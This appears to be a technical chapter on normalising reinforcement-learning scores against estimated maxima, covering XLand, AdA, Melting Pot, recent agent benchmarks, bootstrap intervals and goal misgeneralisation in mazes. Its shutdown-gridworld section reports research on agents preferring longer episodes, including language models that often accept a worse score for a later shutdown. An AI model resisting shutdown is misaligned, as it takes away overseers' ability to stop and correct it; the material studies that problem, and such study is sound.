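Stooke and colleagues examined the roughly 5% of test tasks on which the agent earned no reward and concluded that all of them were impossible, mostly because the goal required making another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. An impossible task has a maximum reward of zero, so it has no normalised score. If 5% of the tasks are impossible, the agent scored at least 0.82 on 90 out of every 95 solvable tasks, or about 95%. This figure depends on the judgement that the failed tasks were impossible, since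 excluding tasks that were only difficult after seeing the results would inflate it.

No return can exceed 900, and this limit provides a check that needs no reference agents. On 42 hand-designed tasks, the final agent's average return was 585, so it achieved at least 585/900 = 65% of the optimum on average. The correct score lies between this lower bound and the score obtained by dividing by the best agent's true expected return, which is too high.

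### AdA: fine-tuning on the test tasks

Two years later, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) used a simpler reference. Its agent, AdA, plays an extended version of XLand in which objects can combine or disappear according to rules that may be hidden. AdA gets several attempts, called trials, at the same task, and only the reward from the last trial counts. The world resets between trials but AdA's memory doesn't, so it can experiment first and use what it has learned later.

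The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same distribution as its training tasks. To get a reference, they trained a copy of AdA further on the test tasks, then measured its last-trial reward with different numbers of trials, up to 13. They used the highest result on each task as the denominator for scores on that task.

Scores can exceed 1 because of measurement noise or because the evaluated agent is better than the fine-tuned copy. The fine-tuned copy is deliberately given the unfair advantage of training on the test tasks, which makes it a more demanding reference than agents that have never seen them. But fine-tuning is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

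The team usually summarises the 1,000 scores by their 20th percentile, alongside the median. A 20th percentile of 0.5 means the agent scores at least 0.5 on 80% of the tested tasks. This percentile would be the same whether the agent scored 0.45 or zero on the other 20%. Larger networks improved the 20th percentile more than the median, so the median alone would understate their benefit.

Even with 1,000 tasks, the 20th percentile has sampling error. The number of tested tasks that fall below the population's true 20th percentile has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000\times0.2\times0.8}$, or about 13. A 95% task-sampling interval for the percentile therefore runs roughly from the 175th-lowest score to the 225th-lowest. A guarantee about the share of future tasks needs a different calculation.

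Noise also pushes low percentiles down. Suppose an agent's true score is 0.8 on every task, but each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 20th percentile of the measured scores will be about 0.72, because the lowest measurements are the ones with large negative errors. Running more rollouts per task reduces this bias, but sampling more tasks doesn't.

The choice of denominator can matter a lot when comparing AdA with people. The team recruited 100 human players for 30 hand-designed tasks. One graph shows AdA's and the players' scores divided by the usual reference. Another also divides each group's results by that group's own maximum, because some players had reported lag in the game. The second graph removes any difference in skill between AdA and the players, but it can still support the claim that both improved over a similar number of trials.

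The team compared AdA's design choices using one training seed each, having seen low variation between seeds, so the results give little information about how much scores vary between training seeds. The team also warns against comparing scores between parts of the paper, because the training configurations differ.

### When the reference moves

When someone trains a better agent, the estimated maximum reward rises and every existing policy's normalized score falls. The same happens on leaderboards that set the best entrant's score to 1.

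The reference can also fall in the 2021 method. Suppose we add a third co-player to the example above, and agents P and Q earn 50 and 100 with it. No mixture can now guarantee more than 100, so the reference drops from 250 to 100. Agent Q's own worst case drops from 200 to 100, so its score rises from 0.80 to 1.00 even though Q has not changed.

Stooke and colleagues updated the references for the validation tasks, which they used to guide training, after every generation. They kept the references and co-players fixed for the test tasks, so the test scores in the table are comparable. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same version of the references. Publishing the raw returns would let later researchers recalculate old scores with new references.

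### Why the highest estimate is biased

The Atari study showed that reporting the best of several noisy results inflates a score. When scores are normalized by dividing by the best result, that inflation makes the denominator too large and lowers every agent's normalized score.

Suppose the true maximum on a task is 1 and five reference agents all achieve it. The experimenters estimate each agent's return with an error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected highest of five independent, normally distributed estimates is 1.163 standard deviations above the mean:

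$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j\le5}\hat V_j\Big]=1+1.163\times0.1\approx1.12$$

A perfect policy then scores about 1/1.12, or 0.90. It would score 0.84 with 20 equally good reference agents and 0.80 with 100. Averaging over thousands of tasks does not remove the bias, because it has the same direction on each task.

AdA's reference is also a maximum of measurements, taken at different numbers of trials. Choosing the maximum lowers scores on average. This bias is largest when several trial counts give nearly the same expected reward, and small when one is clearly best. Noise can still push an individual score above 1, as the Adaptive Agents Team notes.

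The bias matters most for scores near 1. The team plots its results on a scale based on the logarithm of 1 minus the score, which stretches the differences near the top. If two agents truly score 0.80 and 0.95, the weaker one falls four times as far short of 1. If the denominators are 5% too high, the scores become about 0.76 and 0.90, and the weaker agent falls only about 2.5 times as far short. Such an error could make the benefit of a larger network look smaller than it is.

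Weak reference agents cause the opposite error. If the five agents achieve only 0.8 of the true maximum, with the same noise, their highest estimate averages about 0.92 and a perfect policy scores about 1.09. Adding reference agents makes it more likely that one of them is nearly optimal, but also increases the bias from taking the highest of several noisy estimates.

Experimenters can remove the second problem by choosing the best agent with half of the rollouts and estimating its return with the other half. The expected denominator is then the chosen agent's true return, which can be below the task's maximum but never above it.

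Another option is to use a high percentile of observed returns as the reference instead of the maximum. Kleuker and colleagues did about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks and, for each task, set a score of 1 at the 95th percentile of the runs' average returns. On MinAsterix, a simplified Atari game, the 95th percentile was 25.3 and the maximum was 57.4, so a policy that returns 25.3 scores 1.00 on their scale but would score 0.44 if the maximum were the reference.

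The 95th percentile depends less on one lucky run, but it also depends on which runs are in the pool. Adding a weak algorithm lowers the percentile and raises every algorithm's score. The estimate can also be imprecise. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, it was 2,710 with a 95% interval of 2,075 to 3,248, so a return of 2,710 could score anywhere from 0.83 to 1.31 because of uncertainty in the denominator alone.

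### Adding the denominator's error to the interval

Suppose a policy's average return on a task is 60 with a standard error of 3, and the reference is 100 with a standard error of 8. The score is 0.60. Treating the reference as exact gives a standard error of 0.03. For independent errors, the relative errors combine as follows:

$$\text{SE}\approx0.60\sqrt{\left(\frac{3}{60}\right)^2+\left(\frac{8}{100}\right)^2}\approx0.057$$

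The 95% interval should therefore run from about 0.49 to 0.71. Ignoring the reference's error gives an interval of 0.54 to 0.66, which is only about half as wide.

How much averaging over many tasks reduces this error depends on whether the tasks share it. Over 100 such tasks with independent errors, the standard error of the average falls to 0.0057. If the same 8% error affects every task, the standard error is 0.048, 16 times the figure that ignores the reference's error. AdA's references all come from one fine-tuned agent, so another fine-tuning run could shift many of the 1,000 denominators in the same direction. The size of that shift can't be estimated from the first run's rollouts.

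A fixed-task bootstrap can include the error in the references:

1. On every task, split each reference agent's rollouts into two halves, once.
2. Resample the evaluated policy's results, and resample each half of the reference rollouts separately.
3. Pick the reference agent with the highest average in its first half, and use its average in the second half as the denominator.
4. Recalculate every task's score and the summary, such as the 20th percentile.
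5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and take the middle 95% of the summaries.

If the reference agents come from a few training runs that each cover all the tasks, step 2 should resample whole runs. A comparison of two policies must use the same denominators for both in each repetition.

Skipping the split would make the bias worse. The original maximum already includes lucky errors, and resampling adds more error before the maximum is taken again. In the example with five equally good agents, the average resampled maximum would be about 1.16 instead of 1.12.

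A bootstrap that resamples tasks needs less extra work because independent errors in the denominators already make the observed scores vary more between tasks. Resampling complete scores therefore accounts for the effect of these errors on the uncertainty of the mean. Accounting for errors shared by all tasks still requires several reference training runs.

The bootstrap is especially unreliable when the denominator is the single highest run. About 63% of resamples contain that run and none can contain a higher one, so the upper end of the interval is the observed maximum. Kleuker and colleagues list such intervals for comparison. On MinAsterix, the observed maximum is 57.4 and its interval is 45.3 to 57.4.

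### Reference agents that failed in Melting Pot

Training an agent directly on the test task does not always produce a usable upper reference. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) tested groups of agents with unfamiliar co-players in more than 250 social situations. They used an agent that acts at random as the lower reference and, as the upper one, "exploiters" trained on each test scenario to maximize their own return. They set the worst agent's score in each scenario to 0 and the best agent's to 1, expecting these to be the random agent and the exploiter.

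In 16 scenarios, the original exploiter did no better than the random agent, even after a billion training steps. Five of these were versions of a rock-paper-scissors game, where an exploiter trained with a different algorithm did well. In the other 11, a score of 1 meant matching the best available agent, even if that agent played poorly. Agapiou and colleagues warn that scores look artificially high where the exploiters fell short.

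The random agent also caused problems. In one cooking scenario it beat all the trained agents, because they got in the way of competent co-players and it did not. In a game called Coins it scored so badly that all the other agents looked good by comparison. The researchers discovered by watching the evaluated agents play that none had learned to cooperate in Coins.

A simple check for these failures is to compare the upper and lower references. If they are close together or in the wrong order, the normalised score means little and the raw return is more informative. Coins would pass this check, so it also helps to have a reference for what good play would earn.

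### How recent benchmarks handle unknown maxima

Some benchmarks now state how much is known about each maximum. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks for AI agents, scores the starting solution as 0 and an estimated ceiling as 1. Only six of its 26 ceilings are exact, such as solving every chess puzzle. Six are estimated engineering limits, four add a margin to the best known result, eight come from a model or a reference solution, and the benchmark's developers chose the remaining two as targets. The leaderboard clips scores to between 0 and 1, so readers can't tell from it when an agent has beaten a ceiling that was too low.

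*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well language-model agents learn 20 unfamiliar games, labels each reference as exact, partial or estimated. An estimated reference can come from a search for good play or from a cap on the score. A search may miss the best play, which makes scores too high, while a cap may be unreachable, which makes scores too low. With separate labels for the two, readers would know which way the error goes.

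Hand-written programs can also serve as references. *Agentick* (2026) has 37 task types at four difficulty levels, with 25 fixed seeds for each combination. Its upper reference is a scripted "oracle" that can use information such as the locations of objects and the shortest paths between them. The developers acknowledge that some oracles are suboptimal on tasks with random elements. The fixed seeds give every agent the same episodes but don't correct for a weak oracle.

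In *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), coding agents wrote each environment, its level generator and a function that estimates the maximum reward on a level. The final benchmark has 36 environments with 358 levels. Because the estimates are approximate, an agent can occasionally score above 100% of the estimated maximum. An estimate that is too high is harder to spot, because a low score could also mean that the agent is weak.

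Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much an agent could gain from using the best learning method for each environment. They tried eight methods on six environments. The highest scores on each environment averaged 46.3%, compared with 43.0% for the best single method. Much of that gain could be luck. The underlying model's average over all 36 environments had a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. If the environments vary independently and by similar amounts, that implies a standard deviation of about 8.5 points for one environment, or 4.9 after averaging three runs. With that much noise, the best of eight equally good methods would appear about 7 points better than it is. New runs of each chosen method would show how much of the 3.3-point gain is real.

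## Shutdown gridworlds: scoring against a known maximum

XLand's developers had to estimate the highest possible return on each task. In a small enough gridworld, a computer can calculate that maximum exactly, so normalised scores have no error in the denominator. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) scored agents this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, using grids of at most 5×5 squares where the agents collect coins until the episode ends.

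The experiments test a proposal for building AI systems that don't resist shutdown. An agent with any of many different goals could achieve more by running longer, which gives it a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences between episodes of the same length but none between episodes of different lengths. In these experiments, an agent counts as having no preference about length if it picks the length at random.

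Each gridworld has a button that delays the end of the episode, so the agent chooses between a short and a long episode by pressing the button or leaving it alone. The training reward is called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) and comes from Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row, 32 times in the newer study. In episode $i$ of the series, a coin of value $c$ earns a reward of

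$$\lambda^{\,N-(i-1)/k}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

where $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $N$ is how many earlier episodes in the series had the length the agent has now chosen, $m$ is the most that any policy could collect at that length, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. Suppose the first four episodes were all long. In the fifth, another long episode multiplies the coin rewards by $0.9^{4-2}$, or 0.81, while a short one multiplies them by $0.9^{0-2}$, or 1.23.

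The agent can't tell which episode of the series it is in, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy picks each length with equal probability and then collects as much as possible.

### USEFULNESS and expected coins

Cullen and colleagues measure performance with a score called USEFULNESS, the expected fraction of the available coins that a policy collects, given the episode length it chose:

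$$\text{USEFULNESS}(\pi)=\sum_{l}\Pr(L=l\mid\pi)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi(C\mid L=l)}{\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}(C\mid L=l)}$$

Here $L$ is the episode length and $C$ is the total value of the coins. A companion score, NEUTRALITY, is the entropy of the choice of length. With two lengths, NEUTRALITY is 0 if the policy always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time.

In the paper's example gridworld, an episode lasts two steps and the button adds a third. In two steps, a policy can collect at most a coin worth 2, but the extra step lets it collect a coin worth 4. If we ignore the small discount for coins collected later, four possible policies score as follows.

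| Policy | USEFULNESS | NEUTRALITY | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses, always gets the 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Presses half the time, always gets the best coin | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Never presses, always gets the 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Always presses, gets the 4 in 80% of episodes | 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 |

The last policy collects more coins than the two above it but has the lowest USEFULNESS. The denominator here depends on the length the policy chooses, whereas on most benchmarks the task determines it. This is deliberate, because scoring by expected coins would reward always pressing the button, the preference DReST is meant to remove. The formula also ignores how well a policy would do at a length it never chooses.

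In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that agents with perfect USEFULNESS and NEUTRALITY can still perform badly, because they give up the benefits of longer episodes. If the 4 were worth 400, the policy that presses half the time would average 201 coins instead of 400. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit. But with two equally likely lengths, it can't exceed half of the larger amount, because half the episodes still collect that amount.

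Cullen and colleagues accept that USEFULNESS differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They plan to measure performance without conditioning on length. Thornley argues that the trained agents would still be useful in practice, because they would pursue their goals as if they were certain they couldn't influence when shutdown happens.

### Results and revisions

The study used 976 gridworlds for training, 96 for choosing settings and 200 for testing. Cullen and colleagues trained general policies for 100 million steps each with PPO and with A2C, another standard algorithm. They compared DReST agents with "default" agents, whose reward was only the value of each coin, and did five training runs for each combination of algorithm and agent type. They calculated both scores directly from each policy's action probabilities, which avoids noise from rollouts.

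The test results below come from the October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, and the training results from the original version in April.

| Agent | USEFULNESS, training gridworlds | USEFULNESS, test gridworlds | NEUTRALITY, test gridworlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.947 | 0.667 ± 0.018 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 ± 0.004 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.911 | 0.635 ± 0.015 | 0.000 |
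| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 ± 0.007 | 0.769 |

On the test gridworlds, DReST agents scored 11% higher than default agents when trained with PPO and 17% higher when trained with A2C. A policy that split its choices 79% to 21% on every gridworld would get a NEUTRALITY of 0.747.

The margins are standard deviations across the five runs, not confidence intervals. A Student's t interval for the difference in USEFULNESS is about 0.05 to 0.10 for PPO and 0.09 to 0.13 for A2C. Luck in training is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps on these 200 gridworlds.

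The April version gave the A2C gain as 18%, although its table implied 17%. Its standard deviations were also slightly smaller, such as 0.016 where the update has 0.018. The increase would be expected if the update divided the sum of the squared deviations by four instead of five, the usual correction when estimating a standard deviation from five runs. The average scores stayed the same.

The study's language-model results changed much more. In these experiments, a model reads about a task and can accept a lower score at every shutdown time in exchange for a better chance of a late shutdown. A summer 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that DReST training cut the average probability of accepting this trade from 0.62 to 0.30 for the model Qwen3-8B. The researchers later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their results. The October update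 randomised the order, used other models and let them reason before answering. In that version, the rate for the larger Qwen3-14B fell only from 80.5% to 67.7%. The summer error bars did not reflect the effect of answer order, because they measured variation between training runs and the same flawed test was used for every run.

For language models, the update estimates NEUTRALITY from eight answers per prompt. This biases the estimate downward, since eight answers from a perfectly balanced model split four and four only 27% of the time. Such a model would average about 0.90, so the highest result, 0.880 for gpt-oss-20b, is close to the highest average one could expect.

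### Why the DReST agents scored higher

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that DReST agents did better than default agents on the test gridworlds. They hypothesize that choosing at random helps prevent overfitting to the training gridworlds. The drop in USEFULNESS from training to test gridworlds was 49% smaller for DReST agents with PPO and 35% smaller with A2C. The PPO results fit the hypothesis well, since the default agents were better in training and worse in testing. With A2C, the DReST agents were already slightly ahead in training, although Cullen and colleagues write that the default agents did better there.

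The comparison also favours DReST for a reason unrelated to overfitting. The DReST reward divides each coin's value by the same maximum that USEFULNESS uses, whereas default agents learn to maximise the raw value. Suppose an agent in an unfamiliar gridworld can take the 2 for certain or try for the 4 with a 60% chance of success. Trying for the 4 earns 2.4 coins on average, so a good default agent should do it. Its USEFULNESS would then be 0.6, while taking the 2 would score 1.

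Even equally skilled agents could get different scores. Suppose every agent collects 85% of the available coins in short episodes and 70% in long ones. An agent that always presses the button scores 0.70, and one that presses it half the time scores 0.775. This 0.075 difference equals the whole PPO gap. To explain the A2C gap of 0.107 in the same way, agents would have to collect about 21 percentage points more of the available coins in short episodes than in long ones.

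Differences of that size are plausible on unfamiliar gridworlds, where a longer route gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. But the published averages combine the two lengths, so they can't show whether this happened, and separate scores for short and long episodes would help. On the training gridworlds, default agents collected over 90% of what was available, so the mismatch between reward and metric did little harm where they knew the layout.

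Dividing by the maximum also affects how much each gridworld counts during training. With raw rewards, a gridworld with 8 coins available has twice the influence of one with 4, which could leave the default agents with less varied experience. In another of the study's experiments, PPO agents trained with DReST on 34 gridworlds had a test USEFULNESS of 0.510 after 20 million steps, while those trained on all 976 had 0.739. Unequal weights probably have a much smaller effect than this reduction in variety, because they don't remove any gridworlds.

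The tuning was unequal too. Cullen and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings for PPO with DReST and 18 for PPO with the default reward, and gave the default agents the network architecture chosen for DReST. They picked the settings after 20 million steps but trained the final agents for 100 million, by which time the default agents had overfitted badly. Stopping each run at its best score on the 96 validation gridworlds might have helped the default agents more. The team didn't use the test gridworlds for tuning, so picking the best settings didn't inflate the test scores.

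The study has no ablation (an experiment that removes one component at a time) to separate the effects of the division by $m$ and the penalty for repeating a length. Thornley and colleagues came closest in an earlier experiment, which removed the division but kept the penalty. They used a single gridworld with one coin worth 1 and another worth anywhere from 0.01 to 100. Both DReST and default agents reached a USEFULNESS close to 1, but they were tested on the gridworld they had trained on, so the experiment does not measure overfitting.

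A better test would set $\lambda$ to 1, which keeps the division but removes the penalty, and train agents on the 976 gridworlds. If these agents also scored about 0.74 on the test gridworlds, the division would be enough to explain the gap. The overfitting hypothesis would look much stronger if they scored about 0.65. Without this test, the results are good evidence that DReST didn't reduce USEFULNESS on new gridworlds, but weak evidence that it made agents better at collecting coins.

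### Two hundred gridworlds from about 25 designs

The test gridworlds include rotated and reflected copies of base designs. A square grid has eight such versions, counting the original. If each test design appears in all eight, the 200 gridworlds come from only 25 designs. The eight versions of a design form a cluster, because an agent that scores poorly on one will probably score poorly on the others.

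Cullen and colleagues kept every version of the test designs out of the training set. A random split of the individual gridworlds would have put copies of most test gridworlds into training and made the agents look better at generalising than they were.

The clusters don't matter for a claim about these 200 gridworlds only. For a claim about new designs, which needs a task-sampling interval, they reduce the amount of information in the test set. With $b$ gridworlds in each cluster and a correlation of $\rho$ between scores in the same cluster, the variance of the average is larger than for independent gridworlds by a factor called the design effect:

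$$\text{design effect}=1+(b-1)\rho$$

With eight versions and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.6. The 200 gridworlds therefore provide about as much information as 30 independent ones (200/6.6), and the standard error is about 2.6 times what it would be if calculated without accounting for the clusters.

| Correlation within a design | Design effect | Effective number of gridworlds |
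|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 44 |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 30 |
| 1 | 8 | 25 |

The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration. What a neural network learns on one gridworld doesn't automatically carry over to a rotated copy, so the true correlation could be much lower. A comparison of two agents depends on the correlation between the differences in their scores, which can also be lower than the correlation between the scores themselves.

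Suppose the difference between DReST and default agents has a standard deviation of 0.3 across gridworlds. If all 200 gridworlds are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.021, so the PPO lead of 0.075 is 3.5 standard errors and looks secure. With 30 effective gridworlds, the standard error is 0.055 and the lead is only 1.4 standard errors. The true standard deviation might be smaller than 0.3, but readers can't check because the paper's tables contain only averages.

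Clusters of unequal size reduce precision further, because a few designs can dominate the average. For these clusters, $b$ in the formula becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of gridworlds. In the training set, for example, 34 designs with eight versions each make 272 gridworlds, and the other 704 are copies of the smallest designs moved to eight other positions on the grid. The 11 smallest designs therefore have 72 copies each and make up 81% of the training set. With a correlation of 0.8, an average over all 976 training gridworlds is about as precise as one over 20 independent gridworlds.

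### Resampling whole training runs and whole designs

Each of these policies plays every gridworld, so the scores form a table with one row per training run and one column per gridworld. As with any general policy, luck in training can raise or lower a whole row of scores together, so the bootstrap has to keep each row intact.

For example, suppose that luck in training shifts all of a policy's scores together, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that each gridworld adds separate luck with a standard deviation of 0.20. With five runs and a fixed set of 200 gridworlds, the correct standard error of the average is

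$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03^2}{5}+\frac{0.20^2}{5\times200}}\approx0.015$$

Mistakenly treating all 1,000 scores as independent gives 0.006. With 2,000 gridworlds, that figure would fall to 0.002, but the correct one would still be about 0.014. Cullen and colleagues avoid this mistake in the standard deviations they report because each run contributes one average.

An interval that covers new training runs and new designs has to resample both:

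1. Draw 25 designs at random with replacement, and take all eight versions of each.
2. Draw five DReST runs with replacement, keeping each run's scores on all the gridworlds together. Do the same for the default runs, with a separate draw.
3. Average each group's scores over the drawn gridworlds, using the same gridworlds for both groups, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

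Step 1 on its own is called the cluster bootstrap. Drawing individual gridworlds would break up the designs and make the interval too narrow.

In the combined procedure, drawing from both the rows and the columns widens the interval because it counts the luck specific to one run on one gridworld up to about three times. Having only five runs narrows the interval, for the same reasons as with Atari. Both errors would be minor if designs differed as much as in the example above. For the PPO comparison, the standard error is about 0.008 from training luck and 0.054 from the choice of designs. Adding new designs would then improve the estimate far more than adding runs or rotated copies.

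### Tasks with a zero or tiny maximum

A score that divides by the maximum is undefined when no coin is within reach, because the maximum is then 0. Every gridworld in the study has a coin within reach at both lengths, but a random generator could easily produce one that doesn't. If the maximum is 0 at both lengths, every policy collects nothing, so the gridworld is useless for comparing policies. The simplest solution is to leave it out and report how many gridworlds were excluded. The maximum is calculated, so this decision doesn't depend on how any agent performed, whereas in XLand it did.

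Scoring is harder when only one length has nothing to collect. Suppose a short episode offers no coins and a long one offers 4, and a policy picks each length half the time and collects all 4 coins in every long episode. If an empty episode counts as 1, the policy's USEFULNESS is 1, but a policy that always chose the short length would also score 1. If an empty episode counts as 0, the policy scores 0.5, which penalises it for being neutral. The cleanest choice is to use only gridworlds with something to collect at both lengths, and to say that the results apply only to those.

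If a gridworld offers only 0.01 coins, collecting them counts as much towards the average score as collecting all 4 coins in another gridworld. When the returns come from rollouts, dividing by 0.01 also magnifies the noise, so an error of 0.005 in the average return becomes an error of 0.5 in the score.

Some researchers add a small constant to the denominator to prevent this. With a constant of 0.1, a perfect policy on that gridworld would score 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. This reduces the gridworld's weight and means that a score of 1 no longer represents perfect play. Scores are easier to interpret if researchers instead set a minimum reward range before the experiment and list the tasks they exclude. When returns can't be negative, the ratio of totals also avoids the problem, because tasks with a tiny maximum get little weight and tasks with a maximum of zero get none, but it has the same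 drawback as a raw average.

Errors in the maximum matter less in training than in scoring. When Thornley and colleagues left out the division by $m$, NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other. They conclude that a rough estimate of the maximum, perhaps based on the returns agents get, would be good enough for training more advanced agents. Scoring those agents would require a more accurate estimate, since an estimate twice the true maximum halves the score.

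## Maze levels: rare failures that an average hides

In the shutdown gridworlds, an average of 0.74 could mean that a policy fell a little short on every task, or that it did well on most tasks and failed completely on the rest. The second possibility is more worrying when the failures share a cause. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy remains competent in unfamiliar levels but pursues the wrong goal. In the paper's mazes, only one kind of level reveals this failure.

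### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

In the simplest environment, Cheese in the Corner, a mouse has 128 steps to find a piece of cheese in a 13×13 maze and earns a reward of 1 for reaching it. In ordinary levels, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the cheese takes the same routes and earns the same returns as one that has learned to go to the corner. The cheese is the true goal, and the corner is a proxy goal, meaning one that calls for the same behavior in most training levels but not in all possible levels.

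In a separating level, the cheese is somewhere other than the corner. A corner-seeking mouse can run to the corner, stay there until time runs out and earn nothing.

In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish are on the same square in ordinary levels and on different squares in separating levels, where reaching the dish ends the episode. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting keys it can't use.

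### Near-optimal on average, or on every level

The two theorems in the study use regret, which is the best achievable expected return on a level minus the policy's expected return:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. If we ignore the small discount for slow routes, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 on ordinary levels and 1 on separating levels.

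Theorem 1 assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training maximises the average return but may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. On each separating level, some policy that is perfect for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than $C$. These levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels the policy meets after training. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training can stop at a policy that is perfect for the proxy but falls short of the best true return by more than $\beta C$ on average after training.

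The proxy-seeking policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on separating levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. After training, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels. With $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.01$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.8$, the policy is within 0.01 of the best average in training and more than 0.72 below the best average after training.

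The theorem shows only that such a policy would pass. Training might find that policy or an equally acceptable one that looks for the cheese, depending on the network and the learning algorithm, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Theorem 2 concerns training that minimises the worst-case regret, the highest regret on any level. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any mixture of levels. The reasoning takes three steps:

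1. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.
2. The trained policy therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level.
3. Its average regret is then at most $\varepsilon$, however common the separating levels become.

This guarantee is strong because it requires low worst-case regret. A policy with an average regret of 0.01 can still fail completely on 1% of levels, which a worst-case regret of 0.01 rules out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every mixture must have a worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. Such a policy is hard to reach through training, which also has to include separating levels, with a reward function that is correct on them.

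### How often training found the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, with two methods that look for levels with high regret. PLR⊥ stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. ACCEL does the same but also adds edited copies of the stored levels. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

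Separating levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training mixture, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The researchers then tested each policy on 256 levels from the generator of separating levels.

| Environment | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
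| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Succeeded at some shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every share above zero with exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

A low score on separating levels could also mean that the mouse couldn't find its way through the maze. To check, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured returns on ordinary levels, which were high, and scored the policies on separating levels by the proxy. The policies that missed the cheese were reaching the corner or the dish, so they could navigate the maze but had learned the wrong task.

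ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable method, succeeding in all three environments at every positive share of separating levels. When the mixture contained no separating levels, none of the main methods could find any to train on. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests still succeeded, because its edits created separating levels.

The thresholds of 10% and 1% are specific to these mazes. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's observation encodes the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which makes the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small shares. Longer training also helped at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

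Even an average over separating levels can hide where a policy fails. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one policy from each training setup on 122 levels with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. Some policies failed to collect the cheese when it was in particular positions.

### How a sample misses a rare kind of level

Suppose someone instead tests the corner-seeking mouse on levels drawn at random from the training mixture. If the mouse fails completely on a share $p$ of levels, that lowers a mean score between 0 and 1 by at most $p$. The probability that a sample of $n$ levels includes none of the levels it fails on is $(1-p)^n$.

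| Share of separating levels | Largest cost to the mean | Chance that 256 levels include none | Levels needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | Almost 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.77 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.97 | 29,956 |

If the sample includes no separating levels, every score is 1 and so is every bootstrap average. The 95% interval then runs from 1 to 1, and more repetitions can't widen it, because resampling only draws levels already in the sample.

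The interval is not much better when the sample includes a few failures. With three failures in 256 levels, the mean is 0.988 and the percentile interval runs from about 0.973 to 1. About 5% of resamples leave out all three failures, so the interval includes a perfect score, which is impossible given the observed failures.

The IQM, which drops the lowest quarter of scores, would be 1 even if the mouse failed on 25% of the levels.

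Walking robots provide a less artificial example. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. On the robot Go1, two of these methods had almost the same success rate on random terrain, 61.6% and 62.3%. On structured terrain that neither had used in training, such as stairs and trenches, their rates were 38.6% and 45.8%. Testing on more random terrain would have made the first comparison more precise, but it would not have revealed the difference on structured terrain.

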